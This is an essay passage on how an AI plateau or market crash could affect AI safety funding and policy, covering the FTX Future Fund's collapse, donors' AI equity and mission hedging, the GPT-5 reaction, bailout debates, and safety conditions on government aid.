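On 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably not honour many of its commitments. They gave no total for the unpaid grants.

Korbinian Kettnaker had begun a four-year PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. The college gave Kettnaker until the end of January to find other money. Kettnaker found none and left on 1 February, Howcroft reported.

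People who had already been paid might have to return the money. Under US bankruptcy law, creditors may be able to reclaim payments that a failed company made shortly before its collapse, even from recipients who knew nothing of any wrongdoing. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had been in touch. By April 2023, none of the recipients the lawyer had spoken to had received a formal demand. But FTX had two years from its bankruptcy to make a claim, and for much of that time researchers could not be sure of keeping the money.

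FTX's lawyers pursued the largest donations first and concluded that the smallest were not worth the cost of recovery. By May 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, according to a court-appointed examiner's report quoted by Open Philanthropy. That total covers donations from the whole FTX group, not only the Future Fund. Effective Ventures, which housed several charities in the effective altruism movement, repaid $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022. It used only money that had come from FTX or that other donors had knowingly given for the settlement.

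These accounts don't show how much research was lost. In *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, Sleegers and Moss surveyed reactions within the effective altruism movement, but a survey of attitudes doesn't measure how many projects were abandoned. It would also tend to miss people who had already left.

### Why the other donors could not simply step in

Open Philanthropy's available assets also fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped, according to Berger (2024) in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. Meta's bad year, in which it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, therefore also reduced the wealth of a major funder of safety work elsewhere.

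When FTX failed, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments for what it hoped would be about a month, but still honoured existing promises and made some urgent grants. It also invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had never received their money or wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It rescued some organizations and spent $753,162 helping individuals change careers.

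Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX, and worked out how far down the list it could fund on a sustainable budget. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, reported that between 40% and 70% of Open Philanthropy's own spending would have met the new, higher standard, with 55% as a reasonable estimate. Karnofsky still expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder.

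Even researchers who had never dealt with FTX lost funding, because a project that Open Philanthropy would have funded in 2021 now had to compete with the best of the Future Fund's grantees.

The outlook for future funding changed even more. Berger said that Open Philanthropy had, "very wrongly, in hindsight", expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. The collapse cut its forecast of money for reducing catastrophic risks by more than half. Where it lacks better data, Open Philanthropy assumes that halving the money in a field doubles the value of the next dollar, because the best projects get funded first. It therefore shifted its priorities towards catastrophic risks.

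AI progress gave Open Philanthropy another reason to do more on AI safety. ChatGPT appeared 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy, and public interest in AI surged over the following months. Berger personally came to expect larger effects from AI, which made avoiding bad outcomes seem more important to him. Even so, by the end of 2023 Open Philanthropy had mainly hired more staff for this work and had not yet increased its grants much. In a plateau, donors might lose money and become less worried about AI at the same time, so the recovery after FTX may be a poor guide to what would happen.

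### Who funds outside research in 2026

Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz has been selling Meta shares for years, which makes the organization less dependent on Meta, but he was also one of Anthropic's first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was another. He invests in AI start-ups and spends the proceeds on safety. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024.

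The largest sums come from the labs themselves. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion. The foundation announced plans to spend $25 billion on health and what it called AI resilience. Later share sales have diluted its stake, but the company's valuation has risen a great deal.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Their shares were worth about $99 billion at the last private price, which made the pledges worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the price in November's share offering, the pledges were worth $112 billion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Their value rose by about 40% in less than a month because the share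 price rose, and it would shrink if the price fell.

| Source | Amount | What is binding |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | More than $750 million in 2023, for all causes | It recommends grants, but Moskovitz and Tuna control their personal money. Money already in foundations must go to charity. |
| Jaan Tallinn | $41 million in 2024 through one fund, and more elsewhere | Personal giving, at Tallinn's discretion |
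| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% of OpenAI in October 2025 | It must use its assets for its charitable purpose. It can change its spending plans. |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their shares, $112 billion at the offering price | Nothing yet. The prospectus calls the pledges voluntary and revocable. |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, about $75 billion at the offering price | A company plan |
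| Anthropic's employees | Unknown, with a company match of up to three to one | Donations are final once made. |

Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the value of all of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price. The company's matching adds to this dependence. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that Anthropic recorded a large non-cash expense for donations of shares. If an employee gives $1 million of shares and the company adds $3 million more, a charity that keeps them all through a 70% fall in the share price has $1.2 million left.

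Few of these promises mention AI safety. Pollard describes charities hoping to interest Anthropic's employees in causes from global health to animal welfare. Many of those employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. By one widely shared estimate, the valuations of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Even 1% of that would be $370 million, more than twice what the Future Fund had awarded across all its causes by September 2022.

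### What a fall in AI shares would do to grants

A donor who holds $10 billion in AI shares and gives away 5% of that a year gives $500 million. If the shares fall by 70%, 5% of the remaining $3 billion is $150 million. A charity that received a fixed share of the donor's budget would lose 70% of its grant, even if the donor still thought as highly of its work.

The donor could limit the cut in grants by spending a larger share of the remaining fortune each year. Karnofsky calculated that, with a real return of 5%, a donor can spend about 8% of the starting sum each year for 20 years. From $3 billion, that is $240 million a year. Continuing to give $500 million a year would exhaust the money in about seven years. If the donor had sold half the shares before the fall, and the proceeds had kept their value, 5% of the remaining fortune would be $325 million.

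A 70% fall is severe but not far-fetched. Nvidia's shares fell by 60% in 2022, as Todd (2024) noted in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*. Todd expected a crash in AI shares to hurt safety funding less than the crypto crash had. Donors keep some of their wealth when share prices fall, unlike when FTX collapsed, and creditors don't usually reclaim grants. But safety donors in 2026 have much more of their wealth in AI than they had when Todd wrote, because the companies have grown so fast.

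Outside safety research could still have more money after a crash than it has had so far. If Anthropic's founders kept their pledges, a 70% fall from the offering price would leave about $34 billion, and spending 5% of that a year would provide $1.7 billion annually. The founders could also sell some shares before the fall. The organizations most at risk are those that expand because of this year's share prices and then have to pay the salaries during a plateau.

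### The argument for keeping the shares

Some donors have a reason to keep AI shares despite this risk. If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise, and safety research will probably be more urgent. If AI stalls, they have less money but also less need for it. This strategy, called mission hedging, means investing in something that pays most when the problem a donor cares about gets worse. For example, a climate charity might hold oil shares and spend the profits on fighting climate change.

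Suppose fast progress and a plateau are equally likely. AI shares worth $10 billion would grow to $20 billion with fast progress and fall to $3 billion in a plateau. The same amount in a diversified portfolio would grow to $11.5 billion either way, which equals the average outcome for the AI shares. If a dollar of safety spending did equal good in both cases, regardless of how much was spent in total, the two investments would be equally useful. If it did three times as much good during fast progress, AI shares would be clearly better.

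This leaves out diminishing returns, which can be included by using Open Philanthropy's rule of thumb that doubling the money always adds the same amount of value. Suppose that amount is *w* times as large during fast progress as in a plateau, and that this donor is the only funder. An extra dollar is then worth *w*/*F* during fast progress and 1/*P* in a plateau, where *F* and *P* are the sums available in each. The donor does best when these values are equal, which happens when *F* is *w* times *P*.

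| How much more a doubling of funds achieves in fast progress (*w*) | Best share to hold in AI companies | Money if progress is fast | Money in a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | None | $11.5 billion | $11.5 billion |
| Twice as much | 45% | $15.3 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Three times as much | 68% | $17.3 billion | $5.8 billion |

So mission hedging can justify holding many AI shares, but in this example it justifies a portfolio made up entirely of them only if safety funding achieves nearly seven times as much during fast progress as during a plateau. A donor should also consider what other donors hold. If most of them already own AI shares, total funding will fall sharply in a plateau, and a new donor can do more good by holding something else.

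*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* makes a more detailed calculation. It compares investing in AI shares with using some borrowed money to buy a diversified portfolio that offers the best return for its risk. Under most of the assumptions it tests, extra investment in AI shares does worse. Hedging looks better if the shares are very volatile and closely follow AI progress, or if the diversified portfolio performs poorly.

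### When the hedge pays at the wrong time

AI share prices follow expected profits, which can diverge from AI progress. A commercial stall like OpenAI's, a price war or an investment bust could bring the shares down even as AI became more dangerous, and donors who hold them would lose money just when they needed it.

Shares in a single lab are an even less reliable hedge. Anthropic's shares would do best if Anthropic beat its rivals, but a donor who considers it the most careful lab would want more money if a less careful company took the lead. Shares across the industry would be a better hedge, but Anthropic's founders and employees have most of their wealth in one company.

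A donor may also be unable to spend a sudden gain quickly enough. Tallinn's giving is limited partly because stakes in private companies are hard to sell. The Future Fund set aside more than $100 million for its outside grant-makers, but by June 2022, with several months of the programme left, they had awarded only about $31 million, and more than half had made no grants. If AI advanced dramatically within a year, money that arrived during that year would come too late to train researchers who need five years of training.

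For the same reason, safety research needs steady funding. Kettnaker lost a place at Cambridge within three months of the FTX collapse, and a donor's recovery two years later would not have saved it. Some AI research outlasted the AI winters because patient funders supported it while it was unfashionable. A charity whose income doubles one year and falls by 70% the next will struggle to offer researchers such steady support.

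Safety research may even achieve the most during a plateau, if researchers get years with the same strong models and cheap chips. If doubling the funds achieved more in a plateau than during fast progress, *w* would be below 1, and the hedge would leave the donor with less money when it was more useful. The donor should then hold assets that keep their value when AI progress falls short of expectations. I find this objection more persuasive for research on existing models than for work on whatever ends the plateau, which researchers might not be able to study until it arrived.

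### Donors with a stake in the labs

Owning AI shares could also affect what donors choose to fund. Suppose a donor with $10 billion in AI shares considers funding a campaign for stricter safety laws. If the laws would lower the shares' value by 5%, the campaign's success would cost the donor $500 million, as much as the donor gives in a year. The donor could sincerely believe the campaign funding would do more good elsewhere. Critics compare such donors to climate philanthropists who own oil companies. At least one well-known writer on AI safety declined to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour.

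Tallinn argues in his defence that leading AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors who would not have spent their profits on safety. That is a good answer to the charge of speeding up AI, at least for Anthropic, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The conflict could worsen in a plateau, when a donor might have to choose between protecting a shrinking fortune and funding critics of the companies it is invested in.

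Donors can reduce these problems without selling all their AI shares. The donor with $10 billion could sell $1.5 billion of shares now and put the proceeds in a separate charity with its own board. That would cover three years of grants at $500 million a year, even if the remaining shares crashed. The charity could pay researchers for several years in advance and fund work that might hurt AI share prices. Anthropic's founders could do something similar with part of their pledges once they are free to sell, so that this money could no longer be revoked or lost in a crash.

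## The release of GPT-5 and the attention of policymakers

Governments can still fund or require safety research when donors and lab managers lose interest in it. Whether they do depends partly on how dangerous officials think AI is. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, and many commentators took it as a sign that AI progress was slowing. The episode shows how officials reacted when they thought a plateau might have begun, but because the commentators were wrong, it cannot show what a real plateau would do.

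### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

Sam Altman had promised that GPT-5 would be "a legitimate PhD level expert" in any subject. Users posted its mistakes within hours of the release, and about 3,000 signed a petition to get an older model back. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the labs, wrote in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* that the model was barely better than a rival released a month earlier. He argued that making models bigger would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task.

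Newport gave a more technical explanation in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, had stopped producing big gains, so the labs had turned to refining their models for particular tasks. Newport thought it safe to ignore the executives' grander claims for now. The Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall".

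Much of the disappointment was about the product. Users disliked the new model's colder manner, and Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). The name also raised expectations. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that GPT-5 was not a significantly bigger model, and that its time horizon fell exactly on METR's existing trend. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* noted that OpenAI had released several strong models since GPT-4, so GPT-5 was a large improvement on GPT-4 but a small one on a model a few months old. A single launch is poor evidence of a plateau, because the company chooses what to release and what to call it.

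### What officials concluded

On the Saturday after the release, David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the post with the economist Tyler Cowen's endorsement. Sacks said the pessimists had expected one model to start improving itself and leave all the others behind, but the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. He called this situation "Goldilocks" and said AGI was overhyped, though he added that things could change.

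Sacks did not claim that progress had stopped, and he praised the "strong improvement" in the models. His evidence was about the gap between labs, which is little guide to how dangerous their models are. Several labs could reach a dangerous capability within months of each other, and in some models of racing, labs take fewer precautions when they are nearly level. The evidence also came too early to refute the best-known forecast of a rapid take-off, *AI 2027*, which had put the take-off in 2027.

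Mowshowitz quotes Dave Kasten, whose acquaintances in Washington were asking what would happen now that GPT-5 was "a failure". Many of them barely used AI. In *Bubble Politics*, policy researcher Anton Leicht reports getting similar questions.

A change in policy is much harder to show. The Financial Times cited analysts who said that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and now wanted American chips and models to dominate worldwide. A month later another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, did define the AI race as getting most of the world to use American technology, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). But Mowshowitz replied that the administration had chosen this goal months before GPT-5 came out. The launch gave officials a new argument for it.

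Safety legislation moved forward during the same weeks. California's SB 53, now the state's law on frontier AI, was still a bill when GPT-5 appeared. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported both the bill's progress and Marcus's claim that scaling had failed and regulation needed rethinking. By 3 October the law firm Mintz (2025) was comparing SB 53 with other states' laws. New York has since passed a similar law, and legislators in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois have considered their own, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

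None of these accounts mentions a bill that failed or a rule that officials dropped because of GPT-5. This is only mildly reassuring, because the pessimism was brief and legislators had been working on SB 53 for months. If a plateau lasted a year or more, doubts would have time to affect budgets and new bills.

### How the predictions turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025, the month of GPT-5's release, and was more optimistic about AI progress than most of its members.

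| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
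| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

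Progress has still been slower than in *AI 2027*, the boldest scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to 75%.

Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he counts his own mistakes, including a 7% estimate that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, and he credits forecasters with correctly expecting little effect on employment or GDP by now. Marcus's narrower claim, that bigger models alone will not produce AGI, remains unsettled because recent gains came from several methods at once. Many people drew the broader conclusion from GPT-5 that AI would not get much better for a while, and they were wrong.

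Repeated false alarms about a plateau could make a real one harder to recognize. Officials who remember those of 2025 may dismiss the first good evidence of a slowdown, and labs may dismiss it too and keep signing compute contracts.

### Leicht's argument that a plateau is dangerous

A year before GPT-5, Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argued that a plateau would leave governments badly placed for what came next. The argument has six steps:

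1. AI progress may stall because profits disappoint investors or because the current technique reaches its limits. Either kind of plateau would probably be temporary.
2. During a plateau, officials see few new abilities or new kinds of harm. They lose interest in regulation, while companies press them to loosen existing rules so that progress can resume.
3. People take the plateau as proof that earlier warnings were false. They stop trusting the policies based on those warnings, and the people who gave them.
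4. Cheaper compute, energy supplies and trained workers accumulate, so capabilities can jump once a new method or new money arrives.
5. People and businesses build AI into more of what they do. The next generation of models therefore spreads quickly, with less time to find faults while few people depend on it.
6. The new method may have different dangers, which existing safety techniques may not address.

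Governments would then be paying the least attention just before the risks rose fastest.

The reaction to GPT-5 supports the third step, since Sacks used the release to dismiss earlier warnings. SB 53 is evidence against the second step, though that evidence covers only a short period. The fourth step depends on how many chips companies keep buying during the plateau, because a compute overhang shrinks if chip production falls.

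The fifth step has become more important since 2024. Suppose a new model has a fault that seriously harms one user in 100,000. If a million people try it first, about 10 are harmed before the developer learns of the problem. If a billion people get the model in an automatic update, the number could reach 10,000.

Leicht advises advocates not to exaggerate how fast AI will advance, and to admit that a plateau is possible. Governments should have their own staff who understand AI, along with access to the models and tools for testing them. This is good advice partly because it doesn't depend on any forecast. Officials with their own testers could have checked whether GPT-5 was really a failure. Without such testing, they are likely to "ping-pong between concern and complacency" with each release, as the forum post *The biggest fallout from GPT-5's botched launch* puts it.

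Capacity costs money every year, however, and the budget of an office that tests new models is easy to cut when few new ones appear. The Great American AI Act, a federal bill, would give some protection. It would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, into law and authorize $100 million a year for it, according to LawAI. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

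After GPT-5, Leicht thought it was too late for advocates to start hedging. Leicht's advice was that if an AI bubble burst, those who had made bold claims should keep quiet for a while and return when discussion picked up again. That might save their reputations, but it could also leave nobody to defend the testing office's budget.

### Ellen's argument that a crash is an opportunity

Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns for restrictions on AI, expects a crash to make strict rules easier to pass. Ellen's *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025) argues that labs short of money would struggle to fight coordinated efforts to restrict them. Ellen also expects journalists to turn against the AI companies they once favoured, and the public to be angry about the wasted money. Artists, privacy campaigners and families targeted by fake images already have grievances against AI companies, and a crash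 could unite them. Ellen would rather campaign during a crash than wait for a disaster caused by more capable AI.

Readers of the post raised good objections. Google and Microsoft would survive a crash, and a larger company might buy a failed lab. Compute would become cheap, which would help any lab still in business. People would keep using AI, so the surviving companies would still have customers. They might also have more influence in Washington than OpenAI or Anthropic does now.

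Ellen and Leicht both expect a crash to discredit talk of extremely powerful AI and to strengthen people who dislike the industry for other reasons. Ellen wants safety advocates to work with those people, while Leicht fears a populist crackdown that fails to address the most serious risks.

Ellen and Leicht could both be right, because Ellen describes an investment bust while Leicht's 2024 argument is about a plateau. People would have little to be angry about in a plateau without a bust, and their anger in a bust would be mainly about money. The 2008 financial crisis led Congress to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, a large set of rules for banks, and the British railway crash led to closer auditing. Neither precedent suggests that investors' losses would lead to rules on dangerous capabilities.

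### How public attention fades

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes a common pattern in public attention to problems. In the first of five stages, only experts and interest groups pay attention to a problem. Then some dramatic event alarms the public, which enthusiastically demands a solution. Next, people realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices. Many become discouraged, bored or frightened, and interest declines. In the final stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, although any agencies and programmes set up earlier usually continue.

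Downs thought an issue was most likely to fade if it hurt only a minority, if its causes also brought large benefits to many people, and if it was no longer exciting. The risk of an AI catastrophe fits this description well. It has not yet hurt anyone, the same technology is useful to more than a billion people, and much of the excitement comes from new models. Downs's account is based on examples and is not a tested law, but it suggests that attention could fade even without a plateau. A plateau would make it fade faster by removing the new models that keep the subject in the news.

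His account supports Leicht's advice, since an agency created while people are worried can outlast their worry. It also supports Ellen's view that campaigners should prepare before a crash, because public enthusiasm may be brief. It gives less support to the hope that anger after a crash would last long enough to pass a complicated law.

### What holds attention now

AI has plenty of public attention at the end of 2026. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, cited by Our World in Data, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A plateau would address the complaint about speed and make the concern about survival seem less urgent.

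Several other concerns depend more on AI that people already use. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

| Concern | What sustains it | What a plateau would do |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Employers' use of AI | Little at first, because employers could keep finding uses for existing models for years |
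| Electricity bills | Data centres and the power networks that serve them | Ease the pressure gradually, as companies built fewer data centres |
| Children and chatbots | Products already on sale | Very little |
| Security incidents | Existing models and the people who misuse them | Reduce surprises, but each serious attack would revive interest |
| Loss of human control | The expectation of much more capable models | Weaken it the most |

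Children's safety is probably the most durable of these concerns, because people can find the risks alarming without believing in superintelligence. In August 2025, the week after GPT-5's disappointing release, Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation into Meta. Transformer reported that an internal company document had said Meta's chatbots could have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, partly over children's safety, and such cases can last for years.

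Electricity bills are also hard to ignore because most households pay one every month. Transformer cited a projection that data centres would raise American bills by 8% by 2030. Some of that increase could outlast a plateau, since customers may still have to pay for power lines that utilities built for data centres.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but pro-safety campaign groups did well and industry groups did poorly. Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it. The new Congress sits until January 2029, so if a plateau began in 2027, many members who had campaigned on AI would still be in office.

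Policymakers' lasting concerns would not necessarily lead to the safety work most at risk in a plateau. A law on children's chatbots would make labs pay for filters and age checks, but not for research on controlling future models. Rules that require incident reports and outside testing could help with both kinds of work, because a regulator that can inspect a chatbot for one kind of harm already has some of the staff and access it needs to look for others.

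### Whether the government would rescue a lab

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", as Tangermann reported in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. A backstop is a promise to cover losses if a borrower cannot pay. Many people took this as a request for a bailout. That evening, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

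Sacks said the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because if one company failed, others would take its place. Altman said that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. But Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had submitted a policy document proposing that AI data centres qualify for federal manufacturing incentives. On 7 November officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not being considered, according to *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

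In a letter released with the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to rescue it. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argued instead that no technology company is too big to fail.

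A government's refusal during a boom is weak evidence of what it would do in a crash. The United States rescued Silicon Valley Bank's depositors in 2023 although the bank was not on the official list of institutions whose failure could endanger the financial system. The White House's attitude to public money in AI has also shifted. The Jerusalem Post reported that by June 2026 the president was considering government stakes in AI companies.

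Lenders can charge labs less interest if they merely expect a government rescue. Suppose a lender sees a 10% chance of losing all the money it lends a lab for one year. It must charge about 11% interest to break even. If the government guarantees half the loan, the lender can charge about 5.6%. On $100 billion of borrowing, the lab would save about $5.6 billion a year, and taxpayers would face an expected loss of $5 billion. Cheaper loans would also encourage companies to build more data centres, which would make a later glut worse.

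### Ramzanali's plan for a crash

In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026), who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research centre, wants Congress to plan before a crash happens. Ramzanali cites Dodd-Frank as a warning, because Congress wrote that law quickly after 2008 and the largest American banks are now bigger than they were before the crisis. Ramzanali considers both a crash whose damage stays mostly within the technology industry, as it did after 2000, and one whose losses spread through lenders, insurers and pension funds to the whole economy, as in 2008.

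Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies in either case. If the government did give companies relief, the public should get something of comparable value in return, such as shares. The plan would also have Congress:

- ban suppliers from investing in their own customers, if such deals helped cause the crash;
- turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud;
- pay for AI research that companies stopped funding;
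- expand unemployment insurance and create public jobs;
- separate the companies that develop AI from those that own data centres;
- create a regulator for AI and digital markets.

None of the plan's eight main headings is about catastrophic risk, but several of its proposals would affect safety work. A public cloud could offer outside researchers compute at little or no cost, and putting surplus chips under public control would reduce the overhang available to private labs. The cloud would be expensive to run, since electricity for one 200-megawatt campus like Van Nieuwerburgh's would cost about $105 million a year at $60 per megawatt-hour, slightly more than the Great American AI Act would authorize for CAISI. The ban on supplier investment would make it harder for one company's failure to spread, but it would also cut off investors such as Amazon and Nvidia when labs were already short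 of money.

### Whether aid could carry safety conditions

A government can ask a lot of a company it is about to rescue. It could require a lab to reserve a fixed share of its compute for safety research, maintain its monitoring of AI agents and give government testers access to its models. It could also require the lab to publish the results of the outside audits that six companies have already agreed to commission. These conditions need not be expensive. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic's safety research used roughly $1.2 billion of compute a year, about a fifth of what the half-guarantee in the example would save a borrower.

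In a crisis, officials could take some of these terms from existing rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and international rules for frontier AI already have much in common, including published safety plans, risk assessments and measures to prevent severe harm. A rescue would probably be unpopular, giving legislators another reason to demand something in return. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accepted loan guarantees in principle but objects when taxpayers take the risk while executives and investors get rich (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

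Conditions on government aid would bind only the labs that needed it. Google could probably survive without aid, and a rescued lab would complain that the extra duties put it at a disadvantage. A government that took shares in a lab would also have a reason to want it to grow quickly, which is the same conflict of interest that donors with AI shares face. Aid could even make competition more dangerous by keeping open a weak lab that would otherwise have closed.

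Conditions can also expire too soon. In 2020 Congress gave US airlines money for wages on condition that they not furlough or lay off staff involuntarily before the end of September. On 1 October American Airlines and United began furloughing about 32,000 people. A rescued lab could likewise keep its safety researchers until the conditions expired and then dismiss them, perhaps just before someone found the method that ended the plateau.
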